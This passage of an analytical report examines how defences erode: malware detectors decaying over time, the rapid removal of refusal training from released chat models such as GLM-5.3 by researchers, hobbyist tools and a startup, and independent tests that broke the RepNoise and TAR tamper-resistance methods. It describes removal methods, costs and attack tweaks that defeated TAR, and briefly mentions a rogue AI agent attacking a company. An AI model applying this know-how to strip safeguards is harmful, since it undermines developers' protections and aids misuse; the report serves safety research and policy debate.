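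They then trained both detectors on 2014 alone and tested them month by month on the next two years. The average score was 0.58 for DREBIN and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. DREBIN's average recall was 0.48, so it missed about half the malware.

Two newer studies cover a longer period. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. Their best classifier, trained on the first two years, missed 1.7% of malware from that period, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and 64% from 2018 onwards. Its false-alarm rate fell slightly over the same years, so nearly all of the decline in performance came from missed malware. Kamol and colleagues found a similar decline in 858,859 apps, but the two teams share several members and drew on the same archive.

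| Detector and training data | F1 without a time gap | F1 on later apps |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, 2014 (Pendlebury and colleagues) | 0.91, dates mixed | 0.58 over 2015–16 |
| MaMaDroid, 2014 (Pendlebury and colleagues) | 0.83, dates mixed | 0.32 over 2015–16 |
| LightGBM, 2013–14 (Haque and colleagues) | 0.97 | 0.59 in 2016–17; 0.47 in 2018–25 |
| LightGBM, 2013 (Kamol and colleagues) | 0.92 in 2014 | 0.40 in 2016–17; 0.36 in 2018–25 |

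(LightGBM is a standard machine-learning method. Both rows show results from static features, the kind DREBIN uses.)

Decay depends heavily on the data. When Haque and colleagues repeated their test on an older collection of apps, the best classifier fell only from 0.86 to 0.68 over several years. Results also varied widely from year to year. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) warns of "lucky" splits, in which the chosen dates make a detector look better than it is, and recommends averaging over many starting points.

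Detectors for Windows malware seem to degrade more slowly. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on a year of files, most of them for Windows, and found little sign that it got worse over the following 12 weeks. It did noticeably worse, though, on 75 malware families absent from the training data. Canale found a slow decline over 14 months, mostly on new families.

Attackers do not cause all of this decay. Kamol and colleagues compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that ordinary apps had changed more than malware had. Android itself changes and developers adopt new tools, so a detector trained on old apps has learned outdated features of harmless ones. On Windows, Canale found that a classifier that reads a program's raw bytes flagged 0.09% of harmless files built with programming tools represented in its training data, and 29.9% of those built with a set of tools missing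 from that data. This part of the decay has no obvious counterpart in an open-weight model, since a safeguard in fixed weights doesn't weaken just because other software changes.

Language models may slow the decay. *Moirae* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to interpret an app's behaviour, with no training on labelled malware. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while the accuracy of an older detector, CL-Malware, fell from 92% to 62%. *MARD* (2026) reports a similar advantage for another language-model system, but it reports 71% accuracy for CL-Malware on 2021 apps, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The comparison may also favour the newer systems, because a recent language model's training data could include information about malware from those years.

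### Contests on deliberate evasion

Decay studies mostly test detectors on malware written to get past other products. Contests come closer to testing them against a determined attacker. According to a team from UFPR, a Brazilian university, the organisers of a 2019 contest gave entrants 50 working malware samples and the three classifiers that detected them. Entrants had to alter the samples so that the malware still worked but the classifiers missed it, and they could test on their own machines without limit. Someone with open weights can do essentially the same. The security company Elastic, one of the organisers, did not expect the classifiers to be secure on their own. It warned in *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* that, with enough work, an attacker can get past any single component, so a product should have several layers.

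In 2020 the organisers added a track for defenders, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. The winning system withstood a variety of attacks from independent entrants, according to *Against All Odds* (2020), written by the winning team. It combined several classifiers with a "stateful" defence, which takes earlier submissions into account. A defender who runs the system can keep a record of those submissions, but an attacker with their own copy can erase it, so this part of the defence would be of little use in released weights.

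The most recent of these contests took place at a 2025 conference on trustworthy machine learning. Entries had to keep false alarms at or below 1%. In the main test of evasion, the simulated attacker knew which features the detector used and could query it without limit, but did not have the model. The winner was DeepTrust. Its developers, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues, report that it detected up to 266% more of the altered malware than the next-best entry. The large gap shows that defensive technique matters even under a strict limit on false alarms. The result is weaker evidence of how a defence would perform against real attackers, because the organisers used a standard set of attacks, whereas a malware author would search the winning design for its particular weaknesses.

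### How updates keep a leaky defence useful

Pendlebury and colleagues also measured how much performance the detectors regained when updated. Retraining each month on all the newest apps raised DREBIN's average score from 0.58 to 0.82 and MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.68. The detectors and the malware were the same as before, so the difference is a fairly direct estimate of the benefit of updating.

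Full retraining requires someone to label every new app as harmful or harmless, which came to 71,988 apps over the two years. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 a day by hand, so the job would take about 900 days. Most of the benefit came from labelling a small share of the apps. Labelling only the 1% that the detector was least sure about would take about nine days, and it raised DREBIN's score to 0.71. Labelling 5% raised it to 0.78.

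In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) tried to save effort another way, by retraining only when new samples looked statistically different from old ones. Across 400 experiments, this was nearly as accurate as retraining on a fixed schedule and much more accurate than never retraining.

Updating a detector as malware changes does not fully stop its performance from declining. Kamol and colleagues tested two updating methods. The F1 score of the better one, which labelled 400 apps a month, still fell from 0.96 in the first year to 0.71 for 2018 onwards, and the other's fell to 0.21. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier study, also warns that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

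Vendors can also send out a new signature as soon as they have analysed a sample, without waiting for a retrained model. Many products look up unfamiliar files on the vendor's server, so the vendor can change its verdict without updating the customer's machine, and the attacker doesn't have a copy of the whole defence. Governments sometimes help by sharing samples. US authorities did this when they moved against Kelihos, a network of hijacked computers, so that antivirus companies could update their products, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Actions to Dismantle Kelihos Botnet*.

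Several layers of detection help because malware that gets past one may still trigger another. In Canale's simulation, where analysts could tolerate ten false alarms a day, a system that combined warnings about linked people, devices and programs found 81% of the attacks that left traces in several parts of the network. Without following those links, it found 62%. These results are probably a best case because the simulated company recorded everything. On one set of real login records, Canale's detectors found the intruders within the same false-alarm limit only once.

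These measures make evasion a recurring expense, because an attacker who gets past today's version may have to start again after the next update. This helps explain why criminals keep paying to test and disguise their malware. Old malware also remains easy to detect. Joyce and colleagues identified 6,787 malware families in their data, and 12 of them accounted for 34% of the malicious files, so a product that recognises familiar families stops a good deal of malware. Customers will pay for that even though some new malware gets through.

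### When the defender has the attacker's code

Malware authors are defenders too when they disguise their programs to prevent analysis. But once a program reaches a victim, an analyst can obtain a copy, which puts the author in the position of a developer who has released a model. One analyst's findings can then protect every customer of a security company through an update.

Such disguises often fail fairly soon. *An Analysis of Malware Trends in Enterprise Networks* (2019) followed malicious files captured in two organisations. Antivirus products missed 47.7% of them at capture, but only 4.4% when the researchers checked again in July 2018. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that every product on VirusTotal missed at first and at least five flagged in a scan 30 or more days later. Pendlebury and colleagues cite a finding that antivirus verdicts settle after about a year.

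Some of these files may have been detectable from the start. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) describes a system that caught 42% of the malicious files that vendors had initially missed. The figures also leave out the best-hidden malware, because researchers usually rely on antivirus verdicts to decide which files are malicious and so count a file that no product ever flags as harmless. The evidence suggests that disguises commonly last weeks or months, but it can't show how long the most successful ones last.

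Malware can still be profitable under these conditions because it may need to stay hidden only long enough to steal card numbers or encrypt a company's files. Its author can then release a new version. A weight-level safeguard, by contrast, has to hold for as long as anyone wants the capability it blocks. The comparison may make model safeguards look weaker than they are, however, because the analyst only has to recognise the malware, while someone attacking a model has to remove the safeguard without ruining the model.

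## Refusal training in released chat models: how soon it is removed, and by whom

Refusal training is the usual weight-level safeguard in released chat models, and people have been removing it since at least 2023. The early published cases came from researchers showing that it was possible. By 2026 a free program could remove it, and a company was selling access to a model without most of its refusals. People who remove refusal training have had little trouble keeping the model working.

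### Why a model can lose its refusals and little else

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, partly because the model needs it for harmless requests too. For example, finding a software flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal depends largely on a small part of a model's internals, and that models without that part became much more likely to answer.

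The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find security flaws, by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company also trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai could hardly have left out the dangerous knowledge, since skill at security work was one of the model's main attractions, so it could only try to control when the model used that knowledge.

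*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, an American competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, removed the model's refusals as a test. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered one refused between 2% and 12%. The altered model did no worse on science questions, though these are only one measure of ability.

Developers designed refusal training to control how a model responds to users, most of whom can't edit the model. So the fact that people who can edit it quickly remove the refusals is weak evidence about methods meant to resist tampering, such as RepNoise and TAR. It does show how little protection a release has if the developer adds no other safeguard.

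### What removal has cost

In the cheapest published removal of refusal training, and one of the earliest, Qi and other researchers undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples. The experiment was first published in 2023. OpenAI had not released the model's weights, so the researchers used its paid fine-tuning service. The attack also worked on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites this result and a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

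In May 2026 the *Financial Times* and the safety research group Alice published an investigation of a free program that automates the removal of refusal training. The *Irish Times* reprinted the *Financial Times* report as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), and the law firm Akerman summarised the findings for its clients. Anthropic published its figures for GLM-5.3 in September 2026.

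| Date | Model | What removal took | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service | 10 examples; under $0.20 | Gomes, citing Qi |
| 2025 | Not specified | A few dozen examples; minutes | Gomes, citing the UK institute |
| May 2026 | Models from Meta, Google, OpenAI and others | Under 10 minutes on a standard laptop | Akerman |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 2,200 GPU-hours; $4,400 | Vonk, citing Anthropic |
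| September 2026 | GLM-5.3, estimate for an experienced team | About 600 GPU-hours; $1,200 | Vonk, citing Anthropic |

(A GPU is the kind of chip that runs AI models, and a GPU-hour is one such chip working for an hour.)

The dollar cost does not fall over these years. The most recent figure is the highest, probably because GLM-5.3 is so large. Its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, whereas the investigators in May worked on a laptop. The figures also include different costs. The $0.20 covers only OpenAI's charge, not the time of the researchers who designed the attack.

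The skill needed to remove refusal training has fallen. In 2023 an attacker had to prepare suitable examples and run a training job, but by 2026 a program could do everything for models small enough to run at home. The same may happen with large models, judging by Anthropic's two figures for GLM-5.3. An experienced team would need about 73% less computing than Anthropic used, so most of the $4,400 cost came from doing it for the first time. Such experience spreads easily once somebody writes it down or builds it into a program.

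Gomes draws a different lesson from the 2023 experiment. If an attacker can remove refusals through a company's own fine-tuning service, restricting the release of weights doesn't fix the underlying weakness. That is a fair criticism of any company that sells fine-tuning without checking how customers use it. But the company can still reject a fine-tuning job or delete the altered model, and a developer can do neither once someone has downloaded the weights.

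Removing Z.ai's refusal training would cost an experienced team $1,200. Z.ai almost certainly spent more than that on the training, since $1,200 would cover only a few days of an engineer's time. The training did not hold, so a safeguard that does, if anyone can build one, must cost even more. Attackers therefore have a large advantage over developers who rely on ordinary refusal training.

### From release to the first modified copy

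Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights, saying it needed up to two weeks to finish testing and strengthening the model's safeguards. In a wire report by Baptista and Chen, Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said he believed no Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai released the weights on 25 August, three days before its deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

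On Monday 31 August, six days after the weights were released, a startup in Palo Alto, California, launched a commercial version with many of the safeguards removed. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes the product, which the company advertised for offensive security work that other models refuse. Six days is an upper limit on how long the refusals lasted, because someone may have altered a copy sooner without saying so. Vonk also relays Anthropic's observation that modified versions were online within days.

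Six days is about what one would expect from the amount of computing required. If the work divides evenly among 32 rented GPUs, 2,200 GPU-hours takes just under three days and 600 takes about 19 hours. That leaves at least three days for testing and setting up a service. People could also prepare before the release, since Z.ai had announced it and earlier GLM models were available to practise on.

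GLM-5.3 alone can't establish how soon refusal training is typically removed after a release, because it was famous and its capability made it an attractive target. An obscure model might keep its refusals for months only because nobody cares to remove them, so a longer gap doesn't necessarily mean a stronger safeguard. A more useful measure is how long removal takes once someone capable starts work, which for GLM-5.3 was days at most.

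Strengthening the safeguards before release did little to make them last longer. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training was included in the released weights. Delaying the release may have helped more. Axios reports that Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, and for eleven days nobody else had a copy to alter. If the partners used that time to find and fix flaws in their own software, those fixes still protect them now that the refusals are gone.

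### How much the refusals were stopping

Removal matters less if the refusals were already easy to get around. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), the report on Anthropic's tests, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated attacks. The 64% came from giving the model a false explanation, which requires no access to the weights, and the 100% came from the altered model. Anthropic ran each variant 50 times. Zero refusals in 50 runs is consistent with a true refusal rate of up to about 6%, so this result may well agree with the 2% to 12% in the other test.

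Someone with a plausible story could therefore already get GLM-5.3 to cooperate in most attempts. Removing the refusals made its cooperation dependable. That may matter a lot to people who run models as agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps without supervision. If a task has 20 steps and the model has a 10% chance of refusing at each, independently of the others, it will finish the task about 12% of the time. With a 2% chance of refusing, it will finish about 67% of the time. Real refusals are not independent, but a model that occasionally refuses is still much less useful for unattended work than for conversation.

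Some models are released with even less refusal training to remove. In July 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, assessed GLM-5.2, the previous version. It rated the safeguards as mixed and found that they allowed the model to help develop software attacks, so an attacker would not need to remove them for that purpose.

Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against Anthropic's own Claude models with their safeguards on. As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells access to Claude and does not release its weights. Two of the three techniques, including altering the weights, are also unavailable to Claude's customers, so the comparison is not between two kinds of refusal training.

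### Where the modified copies are

Most people who want a model without refusals can download one instead of altering a model themselves. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish open-weight models and other people upload altered versions. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to Stokel-Walker. The site already had more than two million public models in 2025, according to Gomes, so the tagged ones were at most about 0.3% of the total. The count excludes altered models without a tag, and it may include many versions of the same few originals.

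The developer of the free removal program claims that people have used it to make more than 3,500 modified models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, according to Akerman. The developer has an interest in reporting a large number, and one person or automated system can download a model many times, so there may not be millions of users. Still, the downloads suggest demand far beyond the specialists who could have removed the refusal training themselves.

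Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may do all of these on request, but its maker may not have designed it for them. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. A second altered version from the same uploader stayed up, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. The uploader claims this version refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the range Anthropic measured for its own altered copy.

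Other uploaders were still advertising models for offensive use in November, and the makers of one claimed that it had produced working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and left the others up. A rule based on what a model is "designed" for is hard to apply, because the maker's purpose can't be read from the weights and uploaders can easily change the description. If the site enforced the rule strictly, they would probably choose blander names.

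GitHub, which hosts the removal program's code, has a similar policy. It told the *Financial Times* that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has "educational value". A removal program is less directly connected to any particular attack than malware code is, so banning it would be odd under that policy.

Casper and colleagues observe that withdrawing a model from distribution can still make it much less accessible, even though existing copies remain in use. In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, says that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering the modified models to everyone is a separate problem. A takedown would have the most effect on people who lack the skill or patience to look for a copy elsewhere.

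### Who wants a model that doesn't refuse

Hobbyists do much of the visible work of removing refusal training. The developer of the free program calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". People who hold this view don't need to be paid, because they object to a company deciding what a program on their own computer will discuss, and an altered model that many people download brings its maker some reputation.

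Firms have a more practical complaint, that models refuse harmless requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers objected that it refused benign questions about cybersecurity and biology, according to Wright. The Palo Alto startup appears to be targeting developers with this complaint. It says that the model's reasoning and coding abilities carry over unchanged. A spokesperson said that its models still won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Wright reported in October that the company had launched a cheaper version.

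Security testers have a stronger case than most for wanting fewer refusals, because they attack systems with the owner's permission. Investigators of real attacks also need a model that will analyse malicious material. In July 2026 Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse data after a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology attacked the company. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) describes fears that restrictions on American models would drive such customers to Chinese ones. The case shows lawful demand for fewer refusals, though GLM-5.2 evidently did the work without being altered.

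Researchers remove refusals to measure what a model can do, because a refusal would otherwise hide an ability that an attacker could recover. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3, and both Anthropic and CAISI tested American models with their safeguards off, according to Vonk. A developer has good reason to do the same before deciding whether to release weights. According to the *Financial Times*, a person close to Meta said that the company withholds models it judges to pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Refusals should not count as a sufficient mitigation if they can be removed on a laptop in ten minutes.

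Criminals who run a model on their own machines gain privacy as well as cooperation, because nobody monitors how they use it. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, but that private AI agents could help them with many tasks at once. Cost also matters to them, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) puts the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of comparable American models.

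How much removing refusals helps an attacker depends on what the attacker already has. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe attackers by six attributes before testing a model: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Ready-made copies make technical sophistication much less of a barrier to getting a model without refusals, and they save a little money and time. Attackers still need the infrastructure to run a very large model and the organisation to use what it produces.

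### Whether lawful users pay for what criminals get free

Lawful users also want models without refusals, so one worry is that they pay to remove the refusals, somebody uploads the result, and criminals get it for free. This argument holds only if removal costs enough to matter, lawful users cover that cost, and the uploaded models reach people who would not have managed to remove the refusals themselves.

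For small models the first condition mostly fails. If removal takes ten minutes on a laptop, a free copy saves a criminal only ten minutes. The valuable contribution was the removal program, which someone had to write only once and which then worked on many models. Its developer gives it away, so "pays" is a loose description even here. Lawful users gave the developer an audience and a motive, and perhaps tested the program, but provided no obvious revenue.

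For a model like GLM-5.3 the saving is larger. If 1,000 people share a copy that cost $1,200 to make, each person's share is $1.20. The saving matters most to criminals who planned to spend little. In one Anthropic test, eight hours of work by the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, so $1,200 would buy about 59 such sessions. A gang that plans hundreds of sessions could easily afford to remove the refusals itself, but someone who wants to try two or three could not justify the expense.

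Customers of the commercial service pay fees, which give the company a reason to alter each new model quickly. But the company sells access to the model rather than giving away the weights, so a criminal who used the service would have to send every request through an American company that can keep records and close accounts. The company can therefore choose to restore some of the protections that were lost when the weights were released. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor whom Wright quotes, expects a "grey market" of firms offering altered models. How dangerous that market becomes will depend partly on whether the sellers check who is buying.

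Lawful demand probably helps criminals most by giving models with their refusal training removed a legitimate reason to exist. A website that hosted only criminal software would face pressure to close, but Hugging Face can't ban all of these models without also taking them from security testers and researchers, so the copies criminals use stay up with the rest. This would be true no matter who paid to remove the refusal training, and even if removing it became free.

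Nobody has published reliable figures on who downloads these models. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports the program developer's claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. The claim may be true, but the developer gives no count and would be expected to believe it. Even a small share of 13 million downloads could represent many criminals. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October 2026. However, six weeks is a short time to detect an attack and trace it to a particular model.

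### The case for letting people remove refusals

Defenders of removal can point to work that refusals obstruct. Woodward, who thinks free distribution carries obvious risks, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities. A developer can't tell from the words of a request whether the person asking owns the system being tested, so a model that refuses every suspicious request will turn away many honest testers. Someone who runs the model privately can't prove their identity to it, and removing the refusals is the simplest remedy.

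Vonk also favours models that people run themselves for the independence they give, since no supplier can reprice, withdraw or quietly change them. That independence includes the freedom to alter a model, which Vonk acknowledges also lets people remove the refusals from GLM-5.3. Z.ai's licence allows such changes. It is close to the MIT licence, a standard text that lets anyone modify and resell a work, with an added clause that concerns only very large companies.

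Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology whom 何 quotes, doubts that the benefits outweigh the risks, particularly since nobody controls a model after its release. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn". According to 何, he would like to see research into ways for people to adapt a model to their needs without removing nearly all of its restrictions.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can compromise by giving access only to vetted users. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it judged too dangerous for general release, and Fasano and colleagues report that vetted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Schemes like this serve large organisations better than a lone tester or a small firm abroad. If developers widened them and cut needless refusals, some lawful users would have less reason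 to seek out altered models. The hobbyists would still make them, because they object to restrictions as such.

Governments have so far left the choice to developers and platforms. According to Wright, the United States had no federal rule in September 2026 requiring particular safeguards in AI models, and its voluntary scheme for checking new models before release exempted open-source ones. European Union guidelines give someone who alters a model a developer's duties only if the alteration is significant. Gomes argues that removing refusals takes too little computing to count as significant, so the changes that matter most for safety fall outside the rule.

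## RepNoise and TAR: what was claimed and what independent tests found

In 2024, researchers published RepNoise and TAR, two safeguards designed to survive the kind of editing that quickly removes ordinary refusal training. They assumed that attackers would have the weights and fine-tune them, and reported that the safeguards mostly held. Other researchers then attacked the same released models and broke both safeguards.

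### How RepNoise works

Each layer of a language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called representations, which later layers use to predict the next word. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful material in place and only teaches the model to avoid using them. They therefore designed RepNoise to scramble those representations before release, so that an attacker can recover little.

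Training works by adjusting the weights to make some measure of error, called a loss, as small as possible. RepNoise uses a loss with three parts:

L = L_stability + α · L_noise − β · L_ascent

- L_stability is the model's error when it predicts harmless text. Keeping it small preserves ordinary ability.
- L_noise is the distance between the representations of harmful text and random noise. If it reached zero, the representations would carry no information about the text.
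- L_ascent is the model's error when it predicts harmful answers. The minus sign means that training makes this error larger.
- α and β are numbers that set how much the noise and ascent terms count.

A model trained to be bad at predicting harmful answers can stop giving them while its representations still contain the information needed to produce them, and fine-tuning then restores the behaviour quickly. RepNoise applies a noise term layer by layer so that no layer keeps this information in a usable form. When Rosati and colleagues tested a version without the noise term, it was about as harmful after a large attack as a model with no defence.

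Rosati and colleagues also say that a good defence should make attacks take more training steps, keep the model's ordinary abilities, work against harmful examples the developer did not train on, and let users fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. They consider a defence viable if breaking it would take more steps than the attacker can carry out, even if it is not unbreakable.

### How TAR works

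*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), a training method whose main version is designed to keep a model from using dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method that, much like RepNoise, pushes the model's representations of this material towards random values. The unlearning doesn't need to resist tampering at this point, because a second stage of training is meant to make it last.

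In the second stage the developer looks for weights that stay safe after an attack. The objective is to choose the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that results when a simulated attacker fine-tunes θ.
- D_TR is a collection of restricted material, and L_TR is a loss that is small when the attacked model still can't make use of that material.
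- E means the average over the simulated attacks used in training, so the whole first term is the expected harm after an attack.
- D_retain is a collection of harmless text. L_retain is the model's error on that text, plus a penalty if its representations of the text drift from what they were before this stage.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between resisting attacks and preserving ordinary ability.

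Each round of this training goes as follows:

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, the developer measures L_TR on the copy and works out which change to its weights would reduce that loss.
3. The developer applies that change to the original weights, together with a change that keeps L_retain small, and discards the copy.

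TAR applies the copy's correction to the original as an approximation, treating the attack as if it moved the weights by a fixed amount regardless of their starting values. An exact calculation would trace how each original weight affects the outcome of the whole attack, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier approach tried to make the attacker's error large, but models trained this way learned to disrupt the start of the attack, after which the attacker recovered. TAR instead rewards the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words. With this change, the simulated attacker eventually made no progress at any point in the 64 steps.

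### What the inventors reported

Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, then had a separate program score its replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). After the largest attacks, the undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74 and the RepNoise model 0.12 or 0.13. Giving the model extra refusal training made no difference. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the claim as the model consistently refusing over 90% of the test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples. This description is looser because an average harmfulness score is not a refusal rate.

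TAR's developers tested it on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test used as a harmless stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Each question has four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 70.5% without a defence and 24.0% with TAR. The developers then ran 28 fine-tuning attacks, most lasting 1,000 steps and some 5,000. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3%, while models protected by four other methods averaged between 57% and 60%.

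The TAR paper reports that two of its 28 attacks succeeded, both using a kind of fine-tuning that takes less compute. TAR was also much less effective when applied to refusals. After tampering, attackers got harmful answers 63.9% of the time from the TAR model and 72.5% of the time from one with ordinary refusal training. The paper also tested RepNoise, which did no better than ordinary refusal training, at 74.5%, though on an older Llama model.

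The boldest claim was in the abstract of the TAR preprint, first posted in August 2024, which said that adversaries could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning". Other researchers then tested the method, and the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 says "hundreds" instead of "thousands".

### The same attacks, run five times

Xiangyu Qi, who had led the 2023 experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and colleagues at Princeton and Google published their re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR in December 2024. One of them, Peter Henderson, had proposed a forerunner of TAR in 2023, so the group had no obvious wish to see the idea fail. They consulted the inventors of both methods, attacked the models the inventors had released, and mostly used the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their defences could withstand.

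Qi and colleagues began by repeating the original tests with the original code, almost unchanged. Those tests had in effect presented the fine-tuning examples in a fixed order, but the order is normally random and affects the result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, ran each attack five times and looked at the attacker's best result.

Independent researchers tested RepNoise against three strengths of fine-tuning. At two of them, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended model. The researchers also repeated three 1,000-step attacks on TAR. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the other raised the WMDP-Bio score to about 45%. In the new tests, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

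The published figures all fell within the range of the new results, so the inventors had not misreported anything, but they had measured only one result from a wide range of possible ones. An attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once. If a quarter of runs succeed, five runs give a 76% chance of at least one success. Qi and colleagues roughly estimated that a typical attack on TAR took just under 10^18 arithmetic operations, or about one GPU-hour on a modern data-centre chip. At the $2 per GPU-hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3, five attempts would cost about $10.

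Qi and colleagues then replaced the inventors' fine-tuning programs with a widely used one. Attacks on both defences became more reliable, and RepNoise did no better than an undefended model. Part of the reason was a mistake in the original RepNoise test, where the simulated attack trained the model partly to predict the question and the blank filler that pads out short examples. About three-quarters of the test questions had also appeared in the data used to train the defence.

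TAR had a more specific weakness. It appeared to work partly by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, so that the attacker wrecked the model before recovering anything. A small change to the attack's training schedule avoided this instability and recovered most of the knowledge every time. TAR's designers had chosen their loss to avoid protecting against only the first steps of an attack, but they may not have entirely succeeded.

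### Whether the knowledge was gone

Both methods are supposed to remove harmful information from a model. Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the models on data that contained none of that information. If the information is gone, training on other data shouldn't bring it back.

After fine-tuning on 100 chosen examples, none of them harmful, the RepNoise model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained much of its WMDP-Bio score after training on harmless text of the kind that TAR was not meant to affect. The knowledge must have remained in the weights, so both defences are much closer to suppressing a behaviour than to filtering a subject out of the training data.

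The first TAR model tested sometimes showed restricted knowledge without any fine-tuning. It scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio in the test's standard format, but over 45% when the same questions were asked in an ordinary chat format. TAR's developers traced this to training data that was meant to be harmless but contained a good deal of the restricted material. They cleaned the data and released a second model, which did not have the problem.

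Some harmless fine-tuning leaves TAR largely intact. The inventors trained their biology-restricted model on economics texts, more gently than in the attacks. Its score on economics questions rose by five percentage points, while its score on the restricted subject rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. An honest firm that fine-tunes on an unrelated subject may therefore keep the safeguard, which helps against accidents.

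### What TAR did to the rest of the model

A defence has to be judged partly by how much of the model's ability it preserves, because replacing the weights with random numbers would make any model safe but useless. TAR's inventors reported a "modest trade-off", based mainly on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Qi and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks.

| Test | No defence | TAR, first model | TAR, second model |
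|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming problems | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI test) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

On many of these tasks the TAR models produced nonsense. A multiple-choice test can miss this because the model only has to favour one of four letters. The second model, which was better at hiding the restricted knowledge, also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?"

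More surprisingly, the model also answered more harmful requests. Training it to withhold one subject seems to have weakened its general refusals, probably because any further training can erode them. Releasing either model would have made information on that subject somewhat harder to get, but other kinds of harmful answers easier to get.

Few people would choose such a model for ordinary work if they could use the undefended one. A developer could give resistance less weight in TAR's training to keep more of the model's ability, but the model would then resist attacks less well. In the TAR paper's tests, cutting that weight to a quarter raised the general-knowledge score from 54.7% to 62.5%, but also raised the average WMDP-Bio score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%.

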